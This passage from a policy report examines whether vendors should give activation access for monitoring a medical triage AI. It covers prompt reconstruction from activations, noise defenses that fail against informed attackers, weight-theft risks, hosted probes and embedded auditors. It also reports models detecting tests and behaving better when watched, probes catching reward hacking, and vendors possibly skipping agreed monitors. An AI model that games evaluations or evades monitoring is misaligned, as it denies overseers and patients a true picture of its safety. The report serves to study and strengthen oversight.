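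The outputs that vendors already release can also reveal prompts. Dong and colleagues report that earlier methods exactly recovered 25 percent of the same short prompts from token probabilities and 16 percent from output text. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) concludes that no existing method could reliably reconstruct a prompt from outputs in practice. Access to activations therefore increases an existing risk, in many settings by a lot.

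### Adding noise to the activations

The obvious defense is to add random noise to the activations before releasing them. Bell tested 1,536 noise settings on five models, with an attacker who tried to pick the original text from 50,000 candidates. No setting both let the model choose its usual next token at least half the time and held the attacker's success rate to half or less.

Some defenses also looked much better than they were. On Mistral 7B, one kind of noise cut an attacker's success rate to 7 percent, while other kinds that disrupted the model equally left the rate at 93 to 95 percent. But when the attacker knew how the noise was distributed and adjusted for it, the success rate rose to 100 percent. A vendor that claims to have anonymized activations should therefore have to test them against attackers who know the anonymization method.

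Noise may work better for monitoring than these results suggest. Bell, like Dong and colleagues, judged usefulness by how well the model performed after the noise disturbed its computation. But a monitor can read a noisy copy while the model uses the original activations to produce the nurse's answer, so the noise would harm only the monitor. How many wrong answers a probe could still catch has to be measured before a regulator relies on noise as a safeguard.

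### Activations as health data

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that systems which store or transmit activations are effectively handling the user's exact text and should have the same data-protection duties. They note that Hamburg's data protection commissioner has questioned whether model weights contain personal data, in an analysis that did not cover activations. No court or health regulator appears to have ruled on activations specifically.

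Existing law probably already covers many activations. HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, applies to identifiable health information in any form when a hospital or a company working for it holds the data. Data falls outside the law if an organization removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names and most dates, or if an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small. If a prompt contains a patient's name and admission date, a cautious hospital would treat the resulting activations as protected too. If the manufacturer removes those details before sending the prompt, the activations cannot reveal them.

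Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether data is personal depends on whether someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the same coded data can be personal for a company that can identify people from it but not for a recipient that cannot. A recipient without the model's weights would still find it hard to rely on the claim that the activations it holds are anonymous, because Dong and colleagues trained decoders without the weights.

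It is safest to give activations the same access controls and deletion dates as the notes they came from, because someone could recover a patient's words from activations kept after the note was deleted. For accident investigations, a vendor would usually do better to keep the text and recompute the activations, since the text takes up only a few kilobytes and is no more sensitive.

The added risk also depends on who receives the data. The manufacturer wrote or forwarded the prompt, so it learns nothing new about the patient from the activations. An outside auditor may never have seen the prompt. Dong and colleagues consider an authorized safety auditor who secretly keeps activations and reconstructs the text later. An auditor testing a model before approval could avoid the problem by using prompts about invented patients.

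### More ways to reach the weights

Theft of the weights would harm the vendor more than any of the extraction methods above. The thief would have the whole model, could remove its safeguards and could not be forced to give it back. A thief who also found an archive of activations could use the exact reconstruction methods to recover patients' text from it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, identifies 38 ways an attacker might steal weights. It recommends keeping weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems, reducing the number of people with access and strengthening the software interfaces to the model. A hook for monitoring activations works against these aims if it brings in additional servers, outside staff or new code.

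The harm depends on how the vendor provides access. If the vendor runs an outsider's program alongside the model, a malicious or faulty program might expose the weights. A linear probe is much easier to contain, because it is only a list of numbers that the vendor can check and run with its own code. The vendor also has to limit how many different probes an outsider can run on the same text, because enough precise scores from different probes would reveal the activations.

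Exporting raw activations creates another security problem because it makes large outbound transfers normal. Developers can make weights harder to steal by limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold them, and Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per number, fill about 140 gigabytes. At 1.3 gigabytes per exchange, the activations from 300 triage cases a day would fill 390 gigabytes, nearly three times as much. A thief could more easily hide a copy of the weights in that traffic than in a stream of scores.

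### Keeping the monitor reliable

A monitor can become less reliable if users learn how it works or if developers train the model on its scores, because answers may change in ways that lower the score without becoming more accurate. This applies to text-only checkers as well as probes. Keeping a monitor's details confidential reduces the risk, but the regulator still needs enough access to test it.

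### Raw activations, projected values or a single score

The vendor can reduce most of these risks by releasing less data. The table assumes the 80-layer model from earlier and a 1,000-token exchange. A projected value is a weighted sum of activations, like the total a linear probe computes before converting it into a probability.

| What the vendor releases | Size | Risk to the patient's text | Help to someone copying the model |
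|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from every layer, for every token | 1.3 gigabytes | Near-complete reconstruction | Potentially large |
| Activations from one layer, for every token | 16 megabytes | Near-complete reconstruction | Smaller, but still useful |
| Activations from one layer, for the last token | 16 kilobytes | Matching against known texts | Some, over many exchanges |
| Ten projected values for the answer | 20 bytes | Possible leaks of particular facts | Little |
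| One score from 0 to 100 for the answer | 1 byte | Very small | Very little |

Sharing activations from one layer instead of 80 cuts the data by almost 99 percent but barely improves privacy, because one layer can be enough to reconstruct the text. A limit on file size alone would therefore be a poor safeguard.

Projected values are harder to judge. Ten of them cannot hold a whole triage note, but they could reveal whether it mentions pregnancy or HIV, depending on how the developer chose the weights. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found that a vision-language model's highest token scores could reveal image details irrelevant to the question. In some cases, those few scores revealed as much as projections of the full activations. A vendor would have to test each set of projected values for the facts it might leak.

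A single score cannot reveal the text of a patient's note. A whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than 7 bits of information, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17. The score could still be sensitive if the probe detected a particular diagnosis, and a rival might use error scores to discard bad answers before training a model to imitate the original. Highlighting doubtful words in the answer could reveal much more, because it requires a score for every token.

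Reconstruction of patients' text, large archives of sensitive data and heavy outbound traffic are mainly problems with exporting raw activations. Even if only scores leave the vendor's servers, the monitoring software may give attackers a new way to reach the model's weights, and the monitor may become less reliable. Vendors that already run probes for their own purposes have accepted much of the risk to the weights, so requiring them to share one more score would add less of that risk than requiring other vendors to build software from scratch to read activations.

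## How could activations be monitored when the model is available only through an API?

The vendor can monitor activations on its own servers and return a score with each answer. The manufacturer never receives the activations, but the nurse still gets a warning in time to act. Google already runs probes on Gemini, although these detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not wrong answers. Auditors need broader access, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some of them work inside the companies.

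### Using a model without holding a copy

Structured access means that a developer keeps its model and lets others use it under controlled conditions. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) notes that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. An API lets people use the tool without giving them the file. In an early example, OpenAI let approved companies build products on GPT-3 but did not give them the weights. Shevlane was mainly concerned with misuse, but also suggested letting academic researchers run tests on the internals of private models without receiving the models themselves.

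Shevlane points out that the owner of information cannot take it back after sharing it, and that the recipient can easily pass it on. Both problems apply to exported activations. Shevlane gives the example of a sniffer dog, which avoids these problems by signaling that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. Similarly, a monitor on the vendor's servers could send a score that warns the nurse about a doubtful suggestion without exporting the activations.

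Casper and colleagues explain why an ordinary API is not enough for auditors. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they may miss rare failures. They also can't test the parts of a product separately, so a filter on the outputs may hide a fault in the model. And a language model's explanation of its own answer often doesn't match how it reached that answer.

Internal access can also help an auditor show that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to tailor its answers to either group. An auditor could run the same test on the triage assistant to check whether its activations encode a patient's insurance status. The evidence would be weaker if only a simple classifier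 had failed, because a more complex one might succeed.

While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Results from trained text-only checkers have since given it some support for the narrower task of detecting wrong answers.

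### Six arrangements for the triage assistant

The table compares five ways to use or inspect the activations of a vendor's model, and a sixth that replaces the model.

| Arrangement | Who needs to be trustworthy | What leaves the vendor's servers | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor designs and runs the monitor | The vendor | Scores | Every answer |
| The manufacturer trains or tests a monitor that the vendor hosts | The vendor, to run the agreed monitor | Scores and test results | Every answer |
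| An auditor works in a secure remote workspace | The auditor, and the vendor to provide the right model | Findings that the vendor has checked for secrets | Audits |
| Protected hardware or a cryptographic proof confirms which monitor ran | The chip maker, or the designers of the proof system | Scores and a certificate or proof | Potentially every answer |
| Inspectors work on the vendor's premises | The inspectors, and the vendor to provide the right model | A report, often with redactions | Audits |
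| The manufacturer runs an open-weight model | The manufacturer | Nothing, because no vendor is involved | Every answer |

### A monitor that the vendor designs and runs

In the simplest arrangement, the vendor adds a probe to the software that runs its model. The API then returns each suggestion with a number, such as "urgent, error risk 12 percent". The manufacturer's software uses the number to determine whether to warn the nurse.

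The manufacturer can test this monitor without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't have to rely on the vendor's performance figures. It can send past cases through the API, have clinicians judge the suggestions, and calculate how many errors the scores would have caught. The vendor could also explain the monitor's design to the FDA in a device master file.

However, a general-purpose probe might well perform badly on triage notes, and the manufacturer couldn't improve it. In the exam-question study by Mishra and colleagues, changing only the writing style lowered the probes' AUROC by almost 0.1.

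The vendor also has a conflict of interest. Frequent warnings make its model look unreliable, so it may prefer a monitor that rarely issues them. The problem is smaller if the vendor releases a numerical score instead of a yes-or-no warning, because the manufacturer can then choose its own threshold for a warning.

### A monitor trained on the manufacturer's cases

A probe for triage needs the vendor's activations and the manufacturer's records of which suggestions were wrong. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases like this, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The two companies could handle it as follows:

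1. The manufacturer removes names and dates from several thousand past cases and uploads the prompts and answers, marked right or wrong.
2. The vendor's software runs them through the model, collects the activations and trains a probe at each of several layers.
3. The manufacturer uploads new cases but keeps their labels to itself, and the vendor returns each probe's scores.
4. The manufacturer uses half of these cases to choose a probe and a threshold, and the other half to measure how well they work.
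5. The vendor attaches the chosen probe to the manufacturer's account and returns its score with every answer.

The vendor never releases activations. Because it doesn't have the labels for the test cases, it can't tune the probe to them.

Some vendors already let customers retrain a model without seeing its weights. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's API for fine-tuning GPT-3.5, which let customers do this with their own data. Training a linear probe involves far fewer parameters and leaves the model's answers unchanged. The technical obstacles therefore look modest, although a vendor may not think the medical market is worth the effort.

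A manufacturer that wanted to use its own type of monitor would need a less restrictive interface, such as the "flexible query API" that Casper and colleagues describe. Outsiders develop their tests on a mock model that they can fully inspect, then submit the code to run on the real one. An open-weight model could serve as the mock. The vendor would have to examine the submitted code for more than attempts to copy the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that other quantities, such as weights multiplied by activations, may allow someone to reconstruct the weights. They propose a process for developers to object to specific requests and have the disputes settled.

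A probe on the vendor's servers could read the activations for the reasoning that vendors hide from customers, without revealing the text. This is a possible advantage over text-only checkers, though the studies of open models did not test it. For example, if the hidden reasoning included a possible heart attack and then dismissed it, the probe might detect that, while an outside checker would have only the word "routine".

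### How much data each option produces

Suppose a longer consultation runs to 2,000 tokens. In the 80-layer model from earlier, with 8,192 two-byte numbers per token at each layer, one layer produces

8,192 × 2 × 2,000 = 32,768,000 bytes

or about 33 megabytes. All 80 layers produce about 2.6 gigabytes. A monitor that returned one four-byte score per token would produce 8 kilobytes. The table shows what this means for a hospital with 300 consultations a day and a connection of 100 megabits per second.

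| What the vendor sends | One consultation | One day | Transfer time per consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from all layers | 2.6 gigabytes | 786 gigabytes | 3.5 minutes |
| Activations from one layer | 33 megabytes | 9.8 gigabytes | 2.6 seconds |
| One score per token | 8 kilobytes | 2.4 megabytes | Less than a millisecond |
| One score per answer | 4 bytes | 1.2 kilobytes | Negligible |

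Exporting activations from every layer is impractical for live use, but exporting them from one layer is feasible, especially if the vendor starts sending them while the model is still generating its response. The main objections to exporting one layer are the privacy and copying risks rather than the bandwidth.

Storing activations to train a probe is also manageable if the vendor plans for it. Activations from 10,000 such consultations take up 328 gigabytes for one layer and 26 terabytes for all 80. If the probe scores whole answers, the vendor could average the activations over all tokens before saving them, which would reduce the total for all 80 layers to about 13 gigabytes.

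### Probes that already run in production

Google has shown that a vendor can build probes for a leading commercial model and run them at scale. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that Google DeepMind used to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. The probes in the experiments use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. They examine only the user's request, and the paper leaves probes on the model's output for future work. The results don't show that a vendor's probes can detect bad medical advice.

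Probes cost very little to run and add almost no delay, whereas checking every request with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. The best probes classified requests about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro did when prompted to classify the same requests, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

Like McKenzie and colleagues, Kramár and colleagues tried passing only the probe's uncertain cases to a language model. Sending 8 percent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. If the same share applied to triage, 800 of 10,000 consultations would need a second check, and the nurse would get the probe's score at once for the other 9,200.

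Long inputs caused the most trouble. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much for similar results. Part of the problem is that averaging scores over a whole prompt can hide a short suspicious passage. Suppose ten consecutive suspicious tokens each score 4 and all other tokens score −1. The average is 0.67 in a 30-token prompt, which is above a threshold of 0, but −0.98 in a 2,000-token prompt, so the probe misses the passage. One of the new designs averages the scores within every run of ten neighboring tokens and keeps the highest result, which would be 4 for both prompts.

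The same difficulty would arise with the triage assistant, since a single alarming phrase may appear among a page of hospital protocol and years of medical history. A design that keeps the highest score could also produce more false alarms on longer records, because more text means more chances for a high score. The manufacturer should therefore test any hosted probe on full-length prompts.

Other companies also use probes, for different purposes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that the company built probes to detect in real time when a model is cheating at its assigned task. Goodfire sells tools for studying models' internals, so it has a financial interest in the result. Kramár and colleagues also cite two studies by Cunningham and colleagues that found probes to be a promising, inexpensive way to detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

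### Confirming that the agreed monitor ran

A vendor might stop running a probe to save money, or replace it with one that raises fewer warnings. The manufacturer can check for this with little effort by mixing old cases into its live requests and seeing whether their scores have changed. The vendor could still recognize the old cases, so some customers may want stronger evidence.

The vendor could run the monitor in a secure enclave, a part of a processor that runs a program in encrypted memory, which even the computer's owner can't normally read or alter. When the program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The manufacturer compares this fingerprint with that of the agreed monitor. A match shows that the right program is running, but not how well it detects errors. The enclave would also need to contain the language model,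 because otherwise the vendor could give the monitor activations from another source.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to rely on the chip maker. The vendor publishes a code that commits it to specific weights without revealing them. For each score, the vendor produces a mathematical proof that the score was computed from those weights, the agreed probe and the text. Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because it has to cover the language model's billions of calculations.

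Charnock and colleagues conclude that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably need to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations before anyone can deploy them reliably at scale. They add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

Random inspection would be much cheaper. The vendor would record the tokens, model version and score for every answer, and an inspector would rerun a random sample on the vendor's servers. If the vendor had skipped or altered the monitor for 10 percent of answers, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them with a probability of

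1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.995

or 99.5 percent. If it had done so for only 1 percent of answers, the inspector would need a sample of about 300 for a 95 percent chance. This method depends on reruns giving nearly the same scores as the original. The replay check by Oldfield and colleagues suggests that they would, but an inspector would still have to allow for small discrepancies.

### Secure workspaces and visits to the vendor

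To study a model's activations in detail, an auditor can work in a remote environment that the vendor controls. The auditor loads test cases, reads the activations and trains probes there, and the vendor checks the results for secrets before releasing them. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the task requires, and logs of every file the auditor opens.

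For audits that need more freedom than a remote connection allows, Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms at the developer's offices. They compare this with nuclear site visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, would add legal protection.

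Researchers differ on how much auditors add to the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues think a developer's employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. Charnock and colleagues worry that an auditor who works for several AI companies could inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another, although they expect companies can manage this risk.

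Charnock and colleagues also propose three levels of access, to make such agreements easier to compare. The lowest provides black-box access and minimal information about the model, the middle grey-box access and substantial information, and the highest white-box access and comprehensive information. They would use the highest level when a model is far more capable than its predecessors or when the decision to release it depends on the evaluation. Their scheme concerns dangerous capabilities, but a medical regulator could similarly require more access for the triage assistant than for an appointment scheduler.

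### What embedded assessors can see

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It is unclear whether this access includes activations, but it could, because Anthropic's own researchers read them in safety tests.

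In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had deep access and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to describe which important evidence it had to leave out. A device regulator that relied on this kind of assessment would need the unredacted version.

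OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with agreements covering four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Only Goodfire's terms mention the inside of a model. Its researchers will "analyze model internals" to monitor and debug training, which almost certainly involves activations. But their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

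The other three agreements list different kinds of access:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In the first stage, it can use selected models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring records to study whether models work covertly against their developers.
- **METR** can sample answers from saved versions of a model in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and can read transcripts and monitoring records from that run.
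- **Transluce** has six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and some internal evaluations, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains. It can use some of its own tools.

None of these three descriptions mentions activations. An assessor allowed to run its own code on a saved model could compute them, but sampling answers would yield only text. Transluce can ask for more access and will publicly report what OpenAI approved or declined. It says its current access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-level access, and many AI safety researchers think the program falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

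*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with the organization AVERI, argues that some models recognize when they are being tested and behave better as a result. When Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model, the model's written reasoning showed this awareness 0.8 percent of the time. Probes and a tool that translates activations into words found unwritten signs of it 6.5 percent of the time. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to get activations by default whenever they can reasonably suspect such behavior, and to have the same kinds of access as the company's own evaluators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already lists activations among the things that in-house evaluators should have, where appropriate.

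This argument supports activation access for audits. A triage assistant that recognized a regulator's test cases might look safer in the test than in the clinic, and an auditor with access to its activations would be more likely to notice. None of the agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI covers live monitoring of a customer's answers.

### Checking the probe after each model update

When the vendor changes the model, the manufacturer may need new labels as well as a new probe, because the new version may give different answers to the same cases. Clinicians can reduce the relabeling work by recording the correct urgency level for each case, not only whether the old suggestion was right. Software can then grade the new model's suggestions automatically, and the vendor can retrain the probe on them.

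Retraining a probe takes little computation once the vendor has the activations. Kramár and colleagues found that some probes' performance varied considerably with their random starting values, so they recommend training many probes and keeping the one that does best on separate validation data. They also searched for better probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically writes and improves programs, and it found one that probably outperforms earlier designs.

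Testing takes more effort, especially when the new model makes fewer errors. If an update halved the assistant's error rate, the manufacturer would need 20,000 cases instead of 10,000 to find 200 errors. The vendor would have to keep the old version running until these tests were complete. If the vendor couldn't, the manufacturer could instead use a text-only checker such as Pinocchio, which depends less on the particular model.

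### Running an open-weight model instead

A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can read every activation, train any probe and score every answer without a vendor's permission. It also decides when to change the model, so a probe can stay valid for years. But it must pay for hardware, security and maintenance, which can be expensive because the strongest open-weight models are several times larger than the 70-billion-parameter Llama that Obeso and colleagues tested.

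The main drawback is performance, because in late 2026 the best open-weight models are a few months behind the best publicly available closed models. That gap on general benchmarks may matter little or a great deal for triage, so the manufacturer has to compare the models on its own cases.

Better monitoring can make up for some additional errors. Suppose the closed model makes 200 dangerous errors in 10,000 consultations, and an activation monitor on the open model catches 80 percent of that model's errors. By the earlier estimate, a text-only checker on the closed model would catch 72 to 76 percent of errors, 4 to 8 percentage points less, and miss 48 to 56 of the 200. The open model would have as many uncaught errors if it made 240 to 280 in total, so it could make 20 to 40 percent more dangerous errors than the closed model before patients were worse off. This assumes that both monitors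 raise equally many false alarms and that staff correct every flagged error.

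## Should access be mandatory, and in which deployments?

For a product like the triage assistant, regulators have a good case for limiting how many dangerous errors may go undetected, but a weak one for requiring the manufacturer to use activations to detect them. Requiring vendors to host monitors is easier to justify when software acts without a clinician and its mistakes can kill. Most of the published debate is about how much access auditors need and whether people must understand a model before they use it. The second question is separate from monitoring, because a monitor can warn a nurse about a doubtful suggestion without explaining anything.

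### The case for a mandate

If the assistant sends the woman with jaw pain to the waiting room, the people held responsible cannot see inside the model. The manufacturer answers to the FDA. Medical Economics (2026) reports that in most US states the physician remains responsible for any AI recommendation that reaches patient care, and that broad disclaimers from AI suppliers are standard. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says suppliers typically try to disclaim responsibility for outputs, especially when the customer has modified the model. Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, says developers often hold the logs and performance data a hospital would need to explain a failure.

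The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the companies that profit from opaque models are not necessarily accountable for individual predictions. These companies therefore have less reason to look for mistakes or help others find them.

Voluntary disclosure has a poor recent record. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Changes to the indicators and the addition of new companies explain some of the drop, but Meta still lost 29 points and OpenAI 14. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a transparency report fell from 74 to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.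 Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but lack incentives to be highly transparent.

The index measures public disclosure, so a vendor with a low score might still share information privately with the FDA or a customer. Companies that sell mainly to businesses also scored much higher than the rest, and IBM reached 95. Customer pressure may therefore work where customers have enough power.

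Whether buyers can negotiate access to activations depends on who is bargaining. Stanford HAI reports that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, thinks hospitals are in "a great position to bargain" because so many AI companies want their business. But a hospital bargains with the manufacturer, which may not have the activations itself. To get them, the manufacturer has to bargain with one of the few vendors of leading models, and it may be a very small customer of that vendor.

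Compulsory access has exposed serious faults before. A federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the source code of its software for analyzing mixed DNA samples, as Rudin recounts in *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to the US Senate. Concerns about the software's accuracy then emerged, and its use eventually ended. The case involved source code, which experts can read far more easily than activations.

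### The case against a mandate

A law could commit regulators to a technique that is not ready. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of one model. The experiment applied circuit discovery, which looks for the small set of internal connections that produces a behavior, to GPT-2 Small. The model's task was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

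Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, using only options from published software, and converted each resulting circuit into the kind of statement the EU's AI Act requires in technical documentation. Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement. Two of these statements picked at random disagreed 73 percent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behavior to the model's early layers, and the next most common attributed it to the late layers. Even with the most influential choice held constant, statements disagreed 59 percent of the time.

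This is strong evidence against making companies file such explanations, though it covers only one small model and one task. It is weaker evidence against error monitors, because two probes might rely on quite different activations and both work, and a hospital can check either one by counting the errors it catches. A harder problem for regulators is verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, which Orgad and colleagues call "largely unsolved" even for models whose weights are public.

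*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) observes that existing laws mostly set outcomes for transparency without naming a technique. A statute requiring access to activations would depart from that practice, and it could outlast the model designs its drafters had in mind.

Companies may also satisfy a rule without making anyone safer. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, with "statistically significant" results. Cen and Alur point out that the law does not specify which hypothesis the auditor should test and can reward employers for releasing as little data as possible. Similarly, a vendor could meet an access requirement by providing a monitoring hook that no customer uses or a probe that barely works.

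Finally, a rule could reduce the supply of medical AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Rudin, who favors strict rules, also accepts that applying them too broadly could drive companies away from socially useful work. Vendors with fewer customers would face higher costs per customer. If building and maintaining a monitor cost $2 million a year, a vendor with 200 medical customers would spend $10,000 on each, and a vendor with four would spend $500,000.

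The device lobby AdvaMed opposes "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring requirements, according to MedTech Dive. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association sees less need for monitoring when a model is locked, meaning it doesn't change by itself. That exception would hardly apply to a rented model that the vendor can replace. The American Hospital Association reports that many rural and safety-net hospitals have not deployed AI tools because they lack the staff to oversee them, which is a reason to place any monitoring duty on the companies rather than the hospitals.

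It is unknown how many vendors would leave the medical market. That probably depends on whether the rule exposes their models or only requires them to return an additional number.

### Approving a use instead of opening the model

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators should approve particular uses of AI, not models in general, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In a field experiment the paper cites, consultants using AI did better on many tasks, but on one complex task they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. The paper accepts that internal evidence can reveal faults that tests miss, but calls it a fallacy to make such evidence the deciding condition for approval.

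They propose six requirements, which would apply to the triage assistant roughly as follows:

| Requirement | What someone has to show | Possible version for the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defined scope | Real use stays within the approved purpose | Adults in emergency departments, not callers at home |
| Independent checking | Others can test the outputs | Outside clinicians review a sample of suggestions |
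| Monitoring | The company can detect failures and drift | A statistically valid plan for finding missed emergencies |
| Accountability | A named party is responsible | The manufacturer |
| Contestability | Affected people can get reasons and appeal | A patient can ask for a second assessment |
| Revocation | Preset triggers lead to restriction or withdrawal | Suspension when missed emergencies exceed a limit |

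Each requirement scores 1 if the deployment meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A product that met five of the six would average 0.83, but its overall score would be 0 and it could not go on sale.

Konrad and colleagues rate medicine as strong on scope, checking and accountability, but weak on monitoring. They cite a review in which only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI devices had a prospective study planned for after they went on sale. Under their rule, that gap alone would block approval, so their scheme is stricter in one respect than a mandate for activation access.

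The main weakness is that a monitoring plan gets full marks regardless of how well the monitor works. In the earlier example of 10,000 consultations, one monitor missed a fifth of the dangerous errors and another missed nearly three-quarters, yet both could score 1 if their plans were properly documented. The appeal requirement also suits loan decisions better than emergencies, because an appeal does little for a patient who has a heart attack in the waiting room. The paper's evidence includes the 53-point gap from the triage study, which compares two incompatible measures, but its argument doesn't depend on that gap.

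Konrad and colleagues also concede that internal evidence is necessary where it is "the uniquely reliable signal", so their disagreement with supporters of a mandate is partly about facts. If activations were the only way to catch some fatal triage errors, Konrad and colleagues' reasoning would support requiring access. The comparisons with trained text checkers suggest that most errors can be caught without activations, but they don't settle whether this is true of errors that come from gaps in one model's knowledge.

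### Is a model like a licensed surgeon?

Konrad and colleagues compare AI with surgeons. A surgeon may operate after passing examinations and practicing under supervision, and can be sued or lose the right to practice if the results are bad. Nobody first demands a theory of how the surgeon's brain reaches decisions. Konrad and colleagues conclude that demanding such a theory for every AI model would replace the usual standard with a different one, rather than make it stricter.

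The comparison fails in some respects. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Benchmarks* that punishment cannot reform an AI system as it might a person. Companies do respond to fines and lawsuits, so the objection is strongest where the law reaches only the manufacturer but the fault lies in the vendor's model. A vendor can also replace a model overnight, whereas a surgeon's skills change slowly. Finally, a model may be answering nurses in 200 hospitals, so a blind spot in it can endanger far more patients than the same blind spot in one surgeon.

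Hospitals can't read surgeons' brains for signs of error, but a vendor already computes its model's activations and can read them with very little extra effort. The comparison with surgeons is a good argument against making explanation a condition of approval, but it gives no reason to ignore a warning sign that is easy to check.

Stanovsky and colleagues doubt that testing can establish safety at all. Engineers can use physics to infer that a car that survives a crash at 50 kilometers per hour will survive a slower one, but no comparable theory lets them infer a language model's answers in new cases from its test answers. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore want regulators to disregard a model's internals, regulate each use, and require human oversight whenever the risk is high, however well the model does in tests.

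Stanovsky and colleagues overstate the problem. Clinicians who check a random sample of real consultations can estimate the assistant's error rate at that hospital without any theory of how it works, just as pollsters estimate votes. The estimate becomes unreliable when the patients or the model change, but probes have the same weakness, as their poor results on unfamiliar exam questions showed. They also recognize that human overseers may become a "rubber stamp". A monitor that flags doubtful suggestions could help with that if it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

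### The minimum an inspector needs

Cen and Alur compare what auditors can learn from the training data, the training procedure, the model's untrained structure and the trained model. The first three can reveal bad practices, but only the trained model shows how the product will behave, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. They therefore argue that every auditor needs at least black-box access, which they compare to crash-testing a car. Access to the weights would also let auditors inspect every component.

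Black-box tests have practical advantages too. An inspector can test the assistant on invented patient cases before it goes on sale and reuse those cases after the vendor changes the model's design. The tests reveal little proprietary information.

This is an argument for a minimum, and Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always enough. An audit of overall behavior may not reveal whether the model made a mistake in a specific case, which is what a triage monitor has to estimate. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with a duty to monitor activations but doesn't support one.

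Whether an assistant passes inspection can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the law allows dangerous errors in at most 2 percent of suggestions, and an inspector tests 500 cases. An assistant exactly at the limit would make about 10 errors. If the law presumes that the assistant complies, the inspector needs to find at least 16 errors to prove otherwise at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the law presumes that it doesn't comply, the manufacturer can prove compliance only if the assistant makes 4 errors or fewer. With 5 to 15 errors, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

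A company has much more reason to supply evidence when it must overcome a presumption than when it benefits from one. Device law already gives the manufacturer this incentive by requiring it to prove that its product is safe. The vendor lacks the incentive because it doesn't have to prove anything.

### Replacing the model with a simpler one

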